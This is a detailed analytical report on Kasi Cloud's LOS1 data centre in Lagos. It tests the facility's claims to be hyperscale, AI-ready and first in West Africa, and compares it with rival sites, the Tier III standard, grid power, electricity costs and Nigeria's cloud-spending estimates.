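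Agogbua said on the tour that Kasi had designed the building for AI "from day one", although the company did not mention AI in its 2022 announcement. His experience with dense racks at Meta could explain why a building announced for cloud companies also suits GPUs. Nvidia introduced its Hopper generation of chips in March 2022, a month before Kasi broke ground, and Blackwell two years later, according to Analysys Mason's *High stakes for data-centre investors and operators* (2025). The consultancy warns that each generation can change the power density, weight and cooling a building needs, and that a data centre that cannot adapt risks becoming obsolete. Kasi's high ceilings and strong floors should make LOS1 easier to adapt, but they do not determine how much power or liquid cooling each rack can have.

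### Connections to the outside

LOS1's links to telecoms networks are better documented than its provision for links between GPUs. In January Kasi was planning two meet-me rooms, where telecoms operators bring in their cables and connect to each other and to the tenants, at the north and south of the building. By June, AI Magazine described both as built and cited a senior network executive who said each was the size of an existing data centre in Lagos. Tech Economy reports four separate fibre routes into the site. With two rooms and several routes, a fire in one room or a cut cable should not disconnect every customer.

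These connections support the claim to be hyperscale-ready more than the claim to be AI-capable. A cloud company needs many network routes because its users are outside the building. During AI training, most traffic stays among machines in the same hall, so a training site needs fewer telecoms operators.

### Spare equipment and Tier III

Kasi promises N+1 redundancy in its release. N is the number of machines needed to carry the full load, and N+1 adds one spare. If a hall needs four chillers, an N+1 design has five.

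Suppose each chiller works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent. With only the four chillers it needs, the hall would lack full cooling for about 345 hours a year. One spare would reduce that to about nine hours, and a second to about ten minutes. Real buildings do worse, because one fault in a shared pipe or control system can stop several chillers at once.

The release gives N+1 redundancy for LOS1's power, and Tech Economy gives N+2 for its chilled water. Equinix lists the same levels for power and cooling at its LG2 site in Lagos. LOS1 also has two separate power paths, A and B, so one can supply the computers while the other is out of service.

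Lithium-ion batteries keep the computers running when the power supply is interrupted. Kasi houses them in reinforced bunkers under the building, with several kinds of fire protection, because a lithium fire can keep burning without outside oxygen. The first system releases gas at the battery module, others use chemicals to stop the overheating from spreading, and a last one can be used if the whole room has to be given up.

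Tier III requires that staff can do planned work without switching off the computers, so spare machines alone are not enough. Five chillers on a single pipe would meet N+1, but staff could not repair the pipe without shutting down the cooling. An unexpected failure could still interrupt service at a Tier III site. The next level, Tier IV, is meant to prevent that.

The confusion over which Tier III standard LOS1 follows comes from Kasi's own release. NSIA's copy has "TIA 942 Tier III", while the version Kasi Cloud paid to publish on Techpoint Africa names the Uptime Institute. The Uptime Institute's tiers cover power and cooling, while TIA-942, from the American Telecommunications Industry Association, also covers cabling, security and fire protection. The association dropped the word "tier" from its standard more than a decade ago and calls its comparable level "Rated-3", so the wording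 in NSIA's copy mixes the two systems.

Neither version mentions a certificate, an auditor or an inspection date. Equinix lists an Uptime design certificate for LG2 and a certificate for the facility itself at its KL1 site in Kuala Lumpur. LOS1 may have a certificate that Kasi has not publicised, but a company would normally advertise one, especially when the banks it hopes to attract need a Tier III data centre. For now, LOS1 is best described as aligned with Tier III by its owner's account, not as certified.

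Tier III certification would not make the building more suitable for AI. Engineers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last copy after a failure, losing some time and money. A bank cannot rerun a day of card payments, so certification matters more to banks than to many AI developers.

### Three test cases

A building can be large, suited to AI hardware, or full of GPUs without being the other two. The table compares LOS1's first hall with three hypothetical sites.

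| Site | Hyperscale by size (50 MW or more) | AI-capable by design | AI compute installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-density hall with no GPUs | No | Yes | None |
| Older 10 MW building full of GPU servers | No | No | About 4,750 GPUs |
| 100 MW site let to banks for ordinary servers | Yes | Depends on the halls | Little or none |
| LOS1's first hall | No | Partly, with air cooling | None announced |

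The empty high-density hall can fairly be called AI-capable because a developer with GPUs could install them there much sooner than in a building that needed new power and cooling systems. But nobody can train or run a model in it until GPUs are installed, so it doesn't yet add to the country's AI compute.

In the older building, 10 MW of critical IT load could supply about 1,430 racks at about 7 kW each. An operator could give each DGX B200 server the power and cooling of two racks. If 15 per cent of the power went to storage and networks, the building could run about 594 servers, or 4,750 GPUs, using the power of fewer than 1,200 racks. This estimate does not account for the work of rewiring or for the longer cables, which would slow the training of large models. Even so, a building that was not designed for AI would have nearly twice as many GPUs as Kasi's first hall could run at full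 power.

A campus like Kasi's could plausibly be let to banks. *CBN's local data order puts Nigeria's data centres to test* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that Nigerian banks and payment companies have until 1 January 2027 to move their transaction records onto servers in the country. At 8 kW per rack, 100 MW would power 12,500 racks of ordinary servers. The campus would then be hyperscale in size but have no hyperscaler as a tenant, and it could succeed as a business while doing almost no AI work.

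## Whether it is the first in West Africa

Kasi was not the first company in West Africa to describe a data centre as both hyperscale and AI-ready. Rack Centre, a competitor in Lagos, did so in March 2025 and inaugurated its building the next month, 13 months before Kasi's ceremony. Kasi has a better claim to having the largest planned campus and the densest racks, but both claims are based on designs rather than equipment in service.

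### Two earlier claims in Lagos

Africa Data Centres, part of the Cassava Technologies group, opened a Lagos site for large cloud companies several years before Kasi's event. Data Centre Solutions' *Africa Data Centres unveils 10MW data centre in Lagos* is undated, but it describes Cassava, formed in 2021, as recently launched. Stephane Duproz, then its chief executive, said Africa Data Centres had built the site in response to "massive demand from hyperscalers" and other customers who already used its data centres elsewhere. He did not mention AI, so the site matches only the hyperscale part of Kasi's claim.

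Rack Centre claimed to be first in West Africa with LGS2, its second Lagos data centre. It broke ground on LGS2 in April 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Rack Centre launches 12MW data center in Lagos, Nigeria*. Kasi began construction in the same quarter, by MEXC's account. *Rack Centre to Launch W/Africa’s First 12MW AI-Ready Hyperscale Data Centre* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that Rack Centre's chief executive, Lars Johannisson, presented LGS2 at a press conference as "a hyperscale AI-ready data centre in Nigeria". Rack Centre (2025) dates the inauguration to 10 April.

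LGS2 fits the hyperscale label about as well as LOS1 does. Its 12 MW capacity is far below the newer 50 MW threshold, but it could power more than 10,000 ordinary servers, twice the number in the older rule of thumb. Rack Centre specifies ceilings high enough for 70-unit racks, taller than the 58-unit racks Agogbua worked with at Meta. The floor can carry 20 kilonewtons (about 2,040 kg) per square metre, slightly more than the load from one of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets, though such a cabinet would need far more power than LGS2 offers per rack.

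Rack Centre's specification gives a maximum of 70 kW per rack, while Aimuengheuwa reported 50 kW in 2025. Rack Centre may have improved the design since then, or may have counted differently. Each of its six 2 MW halls could power only 28 racks at 70 kW, so most customers would have to use less. Kasi's first hall could power 55 racks at its maximum of 100 kW.

The third part of Kasi's claim, "carrier-neutral", doesn't distinguish LOS1 either, because LGS2 is also carrier-neutral. LGS2 has four meet-me rooms, and Aimuengheuwa reports that Rack Centre connects to all eight undersea cables serving Nigeria.

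### Airtel's 38 MW site and its GPUs

The telecoms company Airtel is building a data centre at Eko Atlantic, a district of Lagos. Its data centre subsidiary, Nxtra, plans 38 MW there, which would make the site larger than LGS2. Airtel had received GPUs for the project by August 2025, nine months before Kasi's ceremony. TechCabal's *Airtel bets on AI with $120 million data centre* attributes the news to Dinesh Balsingh, Airtel Nigeria's chief executive.

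Delivery of the chips does not mean they are in use. The building was still under construction, and neither TechCabal nor allAfrica's *Airtel Nigeria Bets $120m On Ai With New Hyperscale Data Centre* gives the number of GPUs or reports that they are running. Airtel could be using them in another building. If it is keeping them for Eko Atlantic, they may be about three years old when the site opens, and Nvidia has been releasing a new generation roughly every two years.

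The opening date has moved several times:

- In March 2024, at the groundbreaking, Airtel expected to open in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial Afrik's *Airtel Africa commences construction of Nxtra by Airtel's first data centre* (2024).
- Six months later, Techeconomy's *38MW Nxtra by Airtel Data Centre to Open in 2027* (2024) gave a later year.
- In August 2025, reports of the GPU delivery again gave 2026.
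- During a site tour that Emenike (2026), in *Balsingh*, reported on 2 February, Airtel's date was 2028. RegTech Africa reports that Balsingh called this the "previously announced" date and said the project was on track.

The marketing site Brandcom says in *Nigeria's Data Game Levels Up As Airtel Launches NXtra Data Centre* that Airtel has "officially kicked off operations" at Eko Atlantic. This is almost certainly wrong. BusinessDay described the site as under construction during the tour, and Oluka's *Airtel Africa Expands 5G, Fibre, Data Centres* (May 2026), which draws on the company's annual results, says only that the Lagos project had begun.

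The 32 MW planned for LOS1 is critical IT load, meaning power for the computers alone, so it may not be directly comparable with Nxtra's 38 MW. Financial Afrik gives 38 MW as total power and 1.3 as the PUE, which would leave about 29 MW for computers. Developing Telecoms' *Airtel Nigeria to build 38MW hyperscale data centre* gives a PUE below 1.4, which would leave at least 27 MW. If 38 MW is total power, LOS1 would be slightly larger once complete. But BusinessDay calls the 38 MW "planned load capacity", which could mean the computers alone, and then Nxtra's building would be larger.

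Airtel's design also has less dense racks. Developing Telecoms reports more than 3,000 racks of up to 25 kW each. If every rack drew the maximum, they would need 75 MW, about twice the planned supply, so the average would have to be closer to 10 to 13 kW. That is enough for ordinary servers and some air-cooled GPU servers, but well below what Kasi and Rack Centre advertise.

Airtel's budget raises the same doubt as Kasi's. The company has announced $120 million for 38 MW, or about $3.2 million per megawatt. Rack Centre spent the same amount on 12 MW, according to Arbiterz's *Rack Centre Launches Nigeria’s Most Advanced Data Facility, Signaling Digital Ambitions*. That is $10 million per megawatt, which is within Cushman & Wakefield's range for the industry. At industry prices, $120 million would pay for 8 to 13 MW, so Airtel's budget probably covers only a first phase.

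### Other sites in Lagos and the region

MTN, Nigeria's largest mobile operator, opened a data centre in Lagos in 2025 and sells cloud services from it, competing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. MEA Tech Watch's *Airtel Nigeria Plans $120 Million Carrier-Neutral 38MW Hyperscale Data Centre* puts the investment at $235 million. TechCabal's *Equinix to build $22 million data centre in Lagos* reports more than $240 million for 9 MW. At about $26 million per megawatt, the investment is well above the range for a building alone, so it probably includes the servers and software for MTN's cloud. allAfrica contrasts MTN's "cloud-first strategy" with Airtel's emphasis on GPUs.

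Equinix entered Nigeria in 2022 by buying the local company MainOne for $320 million. Its newest Lagos site, LG3, would be the first it has built from scratch in West Africa. TechCabal reported a planned opening in the first quarter of 2026, and in November 2025 Equinix (2025) was already referring to "the opening of our newest data center in Lagos". If Equinix kept to its schedule, LG3 opened before Kasi's ceremony. The site is probably small, since $22 million would pay for only about 1.5 to 2.4 MW at industry prices.

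21st Century Technologies, a Nigerian telecoms company, is working with China Mobile International on what they call an "AI-ready sovereign cloud platform". Telecompaper's *China Mobile and 21st Century Technologies form partnership at Lekki data centre* reports that they are deploying it at 21st Century's existing data centre in Lekki, the same part of Lagos as Kasi. A platform in an existing building could offer AI services before a new building does. But neither company appears to have announced the platform's capacity or number of GPUs, so it is hard to judge how important it is.

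More competitors are coming. Open Access Data Centres plans to reach 24 MW at its newest Lagos campus by 2027. In September 2026, Digital Parks Africa, a South African company, announced a Lagos site for banks and cloud providers and asked the Uptime Institute to assess it for Tier IV, one level above the standard Kasi claims to follow. Tanner's *Digital Parks Africa to build Tier IV carrier-neutral data centre in Lagos* reports that the company gave no capacity, cost or timetable.

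Kasi's claim covers all of West Africa, so a site in Accra, Abidjan or Dakar could also disprove it. Equinix has data centres in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, which it acquired with MainOne. Senegal's government opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, in 2021, built with Huawei's help and a Chinese loan. These countries may have other sites that are closer rivals to LOS1. So even if LOS1 is ahead of the other Nigerian sites, its lead in the region is only provisional.

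The table gives the latest known status of each main site in Lagos. Live capacity is what the operator advertises as available, and customers may be using much less of it.

| Site | Opened | Live capacity | Planned capacity | Highest rack density | GPUs known to be installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasi LOS1 | Ceremony May 2026; start of service unconfirmed | Up to 5.5 MW if in service | 32 MW; campus 100 MW | 100 kW | None known |
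| Rack Centre LGS2 | April 2025 | 12 MW | 12 MW | 50 or 70 kW | None known |
| Africa Data Centres | About 2021 or 2022 | Up to 10 MW | 10 MW | Not known | None known |
| Airtel Nxtra | Expected 2028 | None | 38 MW | 25 kW | First batch delivered in 2025, not known to be running |
| MTN | 2025 | Up to 9 MW | 9 MW | Not known | None known |
| Equinix LG3 | Due early 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | None known |
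| Open Access Data Centres, newest campus | In operation | 1.5 MW | 24 MW by 2027 | Not known | None known |
| 21st Century and China Mobile | Platform being deployed | Not known | Not known | Not known | None known |

### What LOS1 could be first at

Kasi's strongest claim is to the largest planned campus. A 100 MW supply would leave about 69 MW for computers, which is well above Airtel's 38 MW and nearly three times what Open Access Data Centres plans. NSIA used the word "campus" in the title of its May announcement, which fits this reading. Since only one building is up, it would be more accurate to say that Kasi has started what could become the largest campus in Nigeria.

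LOS1 also has the highest published design density, at 100 kW per rack compared with 70 kW for LGS2. But Kasi planned to start with air cooling only, so LGS2 may offer denser racks in practice.

Whether LOS1 was the first new building in the region designed for AI depends on how much AI hardware a building must support to count. Rack Centre also says it designed LGS2 for AI, and finished it first. A minimum of, say, 80 kW per rack would exclude LGS2 and make LOS1 first, but that threshold has no obvious technical basis. Both buildings could power air-cooled GPU servers, and neither offers enough power per rack for Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinet, so a minimum based on real equipment would include both or neither.

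Kasi broke ground in April 2022, a year before Rack Centre. This would make it the first to start only if it was already planning for AI, which its 2022 announcement does not show.

The claim clearly fails on other readings. Rack Centre used the label first. It also has more live capacity, even if Kasi's first hall is now in service, because LGS2's 12 MW is more than twice that hall's size. Kasi has not announced any GPUs, so nothing supports a claim that LOS1 was the first to run them. Airtel was the first to announce a GPU delivery but may not have been the first to run GPUs, since a university or cloud company could have been running a few in an ordinary server room for years without announcing it.

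### How many data centres Nigeria has

Published counts of Nigeria's data centres range from 16 to 22. In 2025 allAfrica counted 16 in operation. UrbanGeekz's *Nigeria’s $250M AI-Ready Data Center to Begin Operations in Lagos*, from early 2026, gives 22 across Lagos, Abuja, Kano, Enugu and Rivers State. Of these, 18 offer colocation and the other four mainly serve telecoms companies or hold backup systems for use after a disaster. If allAfrica left out those four, the counts differ by only two, which new openings could explain.

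A third figure, 17, may be a count for Lagos that people have repeated as a national one. UrbanGeekz reports that Lagos has 77 per cent of Nigeria's data centres, and 77 per cent of 22 is about 17.

The estimates of national capacity are harder to reconcile. Agogbua puts it at less than 30 MW, while TechCabal puts live capacity at 50 to 56 MW. Africa Data Centres, Open Access Data Centres, LGS2 and Rack Centre's older 1.5 MW site together advertise 25 MW. MTN's 9 MW would bring the total to 34 MW, before counting Equinix, 21st Century or the smaller operators. Unless Agogbua's figure is out of date, it can be right only if some of these companies have equipped much less space than they advertise.

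In Rack Centre's publicity, Johannisson said LGS2 would essentially double Nigeria's capacity, which implies a similarly low estimate of about 12 MW before it opened and 24 MW afterwards. But Africa Data Centres and Rack Centre's older site already advertised 11.5 MW between them, which would have left only half a megawatt for all other operators combined. Either Johannisson was speaking loosely, or he was counting only the halls that operators had equipped.

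New construction explains only part of the gap between 24 MW in April 2025 and TechCabal's figure in July 2026. To explain all of it, operators would have had to add at least 26 MW in 15 months. MTN's site, LG3 and the Open Access hall would have added about 13 MW even if all three had opened fully in that period. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each source includes. TechCabal's higher figure fits the list of sites better.

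## Electricity for a data centre in Lagos

Kasi can probably power its first hall reliably if it backs up the Nigerian grid with enough of its own generators. The cost is less certain, because the company does not appear to have published a supply contract or the size of its generators. The whole campus would be much harder to supply, because at full load it would need about 160 MW, or 4 per cent of what the national grid delivers on an ordinary day.

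### How much electricity the campus would use

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) compares the power a whole site draws with the power its computers use:

PUE = total site power ÷ power used by the computers

At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computers. At Kasi's target of 1.6, each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing needs another 0.6 kWh, mostly for cooling. The total draw is the critical IT load times the PUE, and multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the annual energy use in gigawatt-hours (GWh).

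| Part of the project | Critical IT load | Total draw at a PUE of 1.6 | Energy per year at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data hall | 5.5 MW | 8.8 MW | 77 GWh |
| LOS1, all four data floors | 32 MW | 51.2 MW | 449 GWh |
| Whole campus | 100 MW | 160 MW | 1,402 GWh |

If Kasi achieved the PUE of 1.45 that Agogbua gave in December 2025, the first hall would use about 70 GWh a year instead of 77. *Kasi Data Centre* (2022), a listing that the property database Estate Intel has updated since the ceremony, gives LOS1 an initial IT load of 7.2 MW, which would raise the draw to 11.5 MW.

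A partly filled hall has a worse PUE than a full one, because some cooling equipment and transformers use nearly as much power for a few computers as for many. Suppose half of the first hall's 3.3 MW of overhead is fixed and the other half rises with the load. With a quarter of the computers installed, the hall would draw about 3.4 MW to run 1.4 MW of computers, a PUE of 2.5. Applying the 1.6 target to a partly filled hall would therefore underestimate Kasi's electricity bill.

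### What the 100 MW refers to

Accounts differ on whether the substation's 100 MW has to cover cooling as well as computers. In *Kasi Cloud's First Facility to Begin Operations in April 2026*, Osasome lists a "100 MW dedicated power substation", which fits the total Agogbua gave. But The Issues Magazine reports that the substation could support about 100 MW of IT load, and MEXC describes 100 MW of "sellable power", which for a colocation company normally means power for customers' computers.

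At the 1.6 target, a 100 MW supply would support 62.5 MW of computers, slightly less than two buildings the size of LOS1 would need. Running 100 MW of computers would take a 160 MW supply.

The equipment on site appears to be smaller still. In October 2025 Tech Economy reported that the campus had a private substation with a 60 MW transformer. That could run 37.5 MW of computers, enough for the whole of LOS1 but not for a second building.

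The transformer's rating is probably 60 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a common size in Nigeria. The usable power in megawatts is usually somewhat lower than the MVA rating. Two such transformers would deliver roughly 100 MW, which may explain the substation figure. Kasi would then have no spare transformer at full load, and its grid supply would halve if one failed.

### From the grid to the racks

The campus gets electricity through a 132-kilovolt (kV) link to the Transmission Company of Nigeria (TCN), which runs the country's high-voltage lines. Most businesses in Lagos buy lower-voltage power from a distribution company, whose local lines often fail. Kasi's direct link avoids those lines.

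The grid connection is the part of the supply with the best evidence of being in place. TechTrendsKE's *West Africa's First Hyperscale-Ready Data Centre Opens in Lagos* (2026) describes the campus as "directly connected to the national grid", and BusinessDay reports a 132 kV substation on the site. But both accounts rely on the company, and neither gives the date TCN switched on the supply or the amount of power Kasi has contracted. In Kasi's release, NSIA lists the connection among specifications that include the unbuilt 100 MW campus.

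Gas generators and solar panels appear to be at an earlier stage. A week after the ceremony, Oladimeji wrote that gas, solar and batteries "will" power the facility. Kasi has not announced a gas supplier, generator capacity or a start date.

Solar panels on the site could supply only a small part of the demand. Panels covering all 4.2 hectares would have a peak output of about 8.4 MW, assuming 200 watts per square metre. At an average of 15 per cent of peak output, a reasonable figure for cloudy Lagos, they would produce about 11 GWh a year, one-seventh of what the first hall would need. The buildings leave room for far fewer panels. A larger share of solar power would have to come from a solar farm elsewhere, over the public grid.

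The lithium-ion batteries only have to last until the generators start. Powering the first hall's computers for ten minutes takes about 0.9 megawatt-hours. Powering the whole hall for 12 hours, including cooling, would take 106 megawatt-hours, so batteries of this kind cannot replace generators. Kasi has not published the batteries' capacity or any test results.

Four high-voltage feeds then supply the building's two power paths. Agogbua said on the tour that the building could run on any two of them. This protects customers against a damaged cable or a failed switch inside the campus. But if all four feeds start at the same substation, a grid failure will cut power to all of them, and the building will depend on its batteries and generators.

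Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, helped Kasi redesign this system, including the switching between grid and on-site power. AI Magazine reports that the partnership also halved hardware delivery times.

Kasi's reliability depends more on the size of its generators than on its grid link. The Uptime Institute's tier standard treats on-site generation as a data centre's dependable source of power and the public grid as a cheaper alternative. It also requires 12 hours of stored fuel, which for the first hall would be about 28,500 litres of diesel at a typical 0.27 litres per kWh. Kasi's release does not mention diesel. If its generators run only on pipeline gas, Kasi would need to store gas or a second fuel to meet the standard.

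### The condition of the grid

Nigeria's power stations supply very little electricity for a country of about 230 million people. They were delivering 4,331 MW early on 19 October 2026, according to *National Grid Crashes 81 Percent to 675mw, As 9 Plants Go Off* (allAfrica, 2026), and 3,990 MW early on 20 November, according to *Power supply crashes to 781MW as four lines trip* (Esiedesa, 2026). On both days, the country lost most of that supply within hours.

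At least four serious disturbances affected Lagos in the second half of 2026 or shortly before it:

- On 25 June, the voltage became unstable around Lagos. The power generation companies called it a national grid failure, while the grid operator, NISO, called it a local problem confined to "the Lagos axis", as Ojo (2026), in *NISO*, reports.
- In late August, generation fell to 1,132 MW, with ten generating companies contributing. Eko Disco, which distributes power in part of Lagos, began cutting customers off in turn, according to allAfrica's *Discos Embark On Load Shedding As Power Grid Suffers Partial Collapse* (2026).
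- On 19 October, supply dropped from 3,647 MW to 675 MW in an hour, and the number of plants on the grid from 21 to 12. Egbin, a large gas-fired station in Lagos State, was among those that went offline.
- On 20 November, four major transmission lines tripped within 16 minutes, and supply fell to 781 MW. Akpan (2026), in *Four transmission lines trip in 16 minutes, disrupt power supply nationwide*, reports heavy losses in Lagos.

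NISO denied that the June and November events were grid collapses. It also said the October trips affected only a section of the grid, according to allAfrica's *National Grid Trips Multiple Times, Now Stabilised, Says NISO* (2026). The annual count of collapses therefore depends on whose definition is used. The distinction matters little for a data centre in Lekki, which loses its supply in a local failure as well as a national one.

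Kasi's direct link would not have protected it from the October failure, because the trips occurred on the 330 kV network, which feeds the 132 kV lines. A 132 kV link avoids faults on neighbourhood cables, but it still depends on the power stations and the larger transmission lines.

Local supply is improving. Arise News' *FG boosts bulk power supply to Alausa, Lekki by 272MW* reports that TCN doubled the capacity of its Lekki substation from 120 to 240 MVA. The article puts the increase at 192 MW, but an extra 120 MVA cannot deliver more than 120 MW, so 192 MW is probably the substation's new total. The new transformers feed the 33 kV lines that distribution companies use, so they help Kasi's neighbours more than Kasi, and they add no generation.

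Further east, the state government is planning another 132 kV line and a gas pipeline. In Nairametrics' *Lagos says 132kV transmission line will boost electricity in Lekki-Epe* (2026), a senior official calls the area's present supply "epileptic", the usual Nigerian word for erratic.

More gas would help only if the supply were reliable. Gas-fired stations produce most of Nigeria's grid electricity, and fuel shortages often reduce their output. If Kasi's generators drew on the same pipelines, a shortage could affect its main power and its backup at the same time.

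### What the electricity would cost

Kasi has not said what it pays for power, but typical Nigerian prices give a rough estimate. In 2025, distribution companies charged about ₦210 per kWh (about 14 cents at ₦1,500 to the dollar) for "Band A" service, with a promised minimum of 20 hours of supply a day. A large customer on a 132 kV line might negotiate a lower price by buying directly from a power station.

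The cost of gas power depends on the fuel price, the efficiency of the engine and how heavily the owner uses it. The estimate below assumes delivered gas at $8 to $12 per million British thermal units, an engine that turns 42 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, and about 5 cents per kWh for the plant and its maintenance. For diesel, it assumes $0.70 to $1.00 per litre and 2 cents per kWh for maintenance, excluding the cost of the generator.

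| Source | Estimated cost per kWh | Annual cost for a full first hall |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Band A | 14 cents | $10.8 million |
| On-site gas | 11 to 15 cents | $8.5 million to $11.6 million |
| Diesel | 21 to 29 cents | $16 million to $22 million |

On these assumptions, gas costs about the same as the grid, while diesel costs at least 50% more. A site with 20 hours of grid power and four hours of diesel each day would pay an average of about 16 cents. If it ran on diesel for half the day, the average would rise to nearly 20 cents. The diesel estimate is the least stable because it depends on both the oil price and the naira's exchange rate.

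Industrial users in Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, paid about 9 cents per kWh in 2025, while many in Germany and Britain paid 20 cents or more. Electricity in Lagos would therefore be expensive compared with Virginia but competitive with parts of Europe, as long as Kasi rarely needed diesel. Kasi's high PUE would cancel some of that advantage, because a European site with a PUE of 1.3 would buy about a fifth less electricity for the same computing.

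For AI customers, the servers would cost much more than the power. The first hall could hold at most about 326 of Nvidia's DGX B200 servers, which at roughly $500,000 each would cost $33 million a year over five years. Paying 14 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 9 would add $3.9 million to the annual electricity bill, raising the combined cost of servers and power by about 10 per cent. Customers might accept that to keep their data in Nigeria, but they would be less likely to accept frequent power interruptions, which would leave the servers idle.

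### Competition for power and who pays for new supply

Critics of Africa's data centre plans doubt that governments and developers can find the electricity they have promised. In ThisDay's *The Biggest Threat to Africa's Data Centre Race Is the Grid* (2026), Oluwaseyi Ayodeji, who has managed large cloud construction programmes, writes that "a signed deal is not delivered power". Ayodeji's main example is the stalled Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya, a country with large geothermal resources. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) also treats that project as a sign that hyperscale plans need more electricity than the continent's grids can supply.

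Nigeria aims to expand its data centres from about 50 MW of IT load to 200 MW in five years, and the governing party's national chairman has asked where the power will come from, according to *Nigeria Targets 200MW of Data Centre Capacity* (Whitehead, 2026). At a PUE of 1.6, data centres with 200 MW of IT load would draw 320 MW, about 8 per cent of the grid's output early on 20 November.

Households already get very little electricity. Divided equally among Nigerians, 3,990 MW is about 17 watts each, enough for roughly two LED bulbs. The first hall's 8.8 MW would equal the shares of about 500,000 people, and the full campus's 160 MW would equal those of more than nine million. These figures overstate the direct loss to households, because factories and offices also use the grid and Kasi may generate some of its own power. Still, they show why a guaranteed supply for one site could become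 a political issue.

Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, argues that data centres can become private islands of reliable power within weak public systems. His examples come from South Africa and Kenya. In Cape Town, community groups challenged two planned Equinix data centres that could together need 160 MW, the same as Kasi's full campus. They objected that the applications gave too little information about electricity, water, emissions and backup power. He does not oppose data centres, but wants governments to publish their power deals and diesel use, and to require that new contracts add generation.

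Emissions would depend mainly on the fuel. Running the first hall on gas all year would release about 37,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, excluding any methane leaks from pipes and engines. Running it on diesel would release about 56,000 tonnes. The full campus, running only on gas, would release about 670,000 tonnes a year. On-site solar could reduce these totals only slightly because the site lacks space for panels.

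Operators reply that data centres make it easier to finance new power stations. At a Lagos conference in October 2025, Tola Talabi, the head of the Nigerian power developer Elektron Energy, called them "our most compelling customers" because their demand is stable and long-term. Elektron is building a $50 million gas plant on Victoria Island, a business district of Lagos, to supply several data centres and take much of the area off the national grid. Advocate.ng's *Distributed energy systems force Nigerian firms to rethink electricity reliance* reports that the plant will have a capacity of 30 MW and that the Finnish company Wärtsilä will supply the equipment and operate it for five years.

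The argument is sound on costs. Elektron's plant works out at about $1.67 million per megawatt. If investors want a 15 per cent annual return over 15 years, each kWh has to earn 3.8 cents towards the construction cost when the plant runs at 85 per cent of capacity, and 8.1 cents when it runs at 40 per cent. A data centre that draws power day and night can therefore lower the price for everyone the plant supplies, but only if it attracts customers.

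The law now makes such projects easier. Lagos took over regulation of its own electricity market in June 2025. *Odua Investment, Elektron plan 50MW power plant to serve Lagos community* (Azubuike, 2026) reports significant private investment in gas and renewable energy since then. Elektron plans a second, 50 MW plant in the Ikeja area.

Data centres already running in Lagos are the best evidence that reliable supply is possible. The city has tens of megawatts in service. Roger Shutte, infrastructure manager at MTN, which runs one of the larger sites, told the same conference that "Power is not a problem; it's just a challenge." Shutte and the other speakers had an interest in reassuring customers, and the conference's sponsors included data centre and power equipment companies. Still, these sites could not serve banks and telecoms companies if they lost power whenever the grid did. The cost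 of this reliability is unclear because operators rarely publish how much diesel they burn.

Kasi could add to Lagos's electricity supply or compete for it, depending on which source it uses. Power from the 132 kV link would come from existing generation unless Kasi also signed a contract that paid for a new plant. A gas plant on Kasi's campus would add capacity, though mainly for its tenants. Elektron's plant connects to Eko Disco's network, so other customers on Victoria Island can use power that the data centres do not need.

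## Who would use the capacity, and at what price

Kasi can probably find tenants for its first hall, which is about the size of one year's growth in Nigeria's data centre market. To fill the whole campus, it would need about as many customers as the entire market is likely to have in 2030. Even full halls would keep only part of Nigeria's foreign cloud spending at home, because the servers and much of the software would still come from abroad.

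### Where the $850 million figure comes from

According to *Kasi Cloud unveils 100MW data centre* (Akintaro, 2026), Kasi presented its figure of $850 million for yearly spending on foreign cloud as its own estimate. The earliest known source for the figure is a competitor, MTN Nigeria. BusinessDay reports that Lynda Saint-Nwafor, MTN Nigeria's chief enterprise business officer, said in mid-2025 that Nigerian businesses had spent between $600 million and $850 million on cloud services in 2024. She was launching MTN's own cloud service at the time and does not appear to have explained how she reached the range, and later accounts gave only the upper figure.

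Reports also differ on what the figure measures. In BusinessDay, Saint-Nwafor describes it as what businesses spent on cloud services, while Tech Economy quotes her saying that hyperscalers take the money "out of Nigeria". These are different amounts if some customers buy from Nigerian providers or through local resellers. In 2026, The Guardian Nigeria's *M’East crisis exposes costly weakness in Nigeria’s cloud economy* credited her with an $850 million estimate for offshore hosting and cloud services.

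According to Ajayi (2026), in *Nigeria loses ₦1.13tn yearly to foreign cloud dependency*, Melanie Hui, who heads the technology philanthropy Luminate, gave the same figure in October 2026 and attributed it to research her organisation had commissioned. Luminate does not appear to have published the study. It may independently confirm the figure, but it could also be repeating MTN's estimate, since the result exactly matches the top of MTN's range.

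The $850 million is plausible as a total for all cloud services. Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, puts the Nigerian market at $1.03 billion in 2025, and Statista puts it at $1.63 billion. Only $500 million of Statista's figure is for infrastructure as a service, or rented servers and storage. Much of the rest is for software that companies use online, such as email and accounting. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria launches national cloud taskforce* also describes the $850 million as covering computing, storage and "other digital services".

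A data centre in Lekki can replace rented servers much more easily than rented software. A company that uses Microsoft's email has to pay Microsoft wherever the servers are. If the $850 million is divided in the same proportions as Statista's market figures, only about $260 million of it is for infrastructure.

The government expects a much smaller saving of about $50 million a year from moving financial data to Nigeria, its first big push to bring data home, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). That is 6 per cent of the $850 million, although finance is the country's most digitalised industry. The ten largest banks spent ₦177.91 billion on information technology in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend roughly $530 million a year, using Ajayi's exchange rate. If the government's estimate is right, offshore hosting is a small part of what banks spend on technology.

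### Whether Nigeria needs 1.9 GW

Agogbua told BusinessDay that Nigeria may need about 1,900 MW of data centres to become adequately digitised. He credited the estimate to the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), but the agency does not use it in its *National Cloud Investment Strategy*, published in August 2026. NITDA had not yet settled how much capacity Nigeria already has. It promised a baseline by the end of 2026 and a numerical target by the end of 2027.

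Forecasts of what companies will build are far lower:

- All of Africa had 410 MW in service in 2025, according to Knight Frank's *Data Centres*, a forecast by the property consultancy.
- The continent will reach about 1,200 MW by 2030, according to an industry study reported by Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*.
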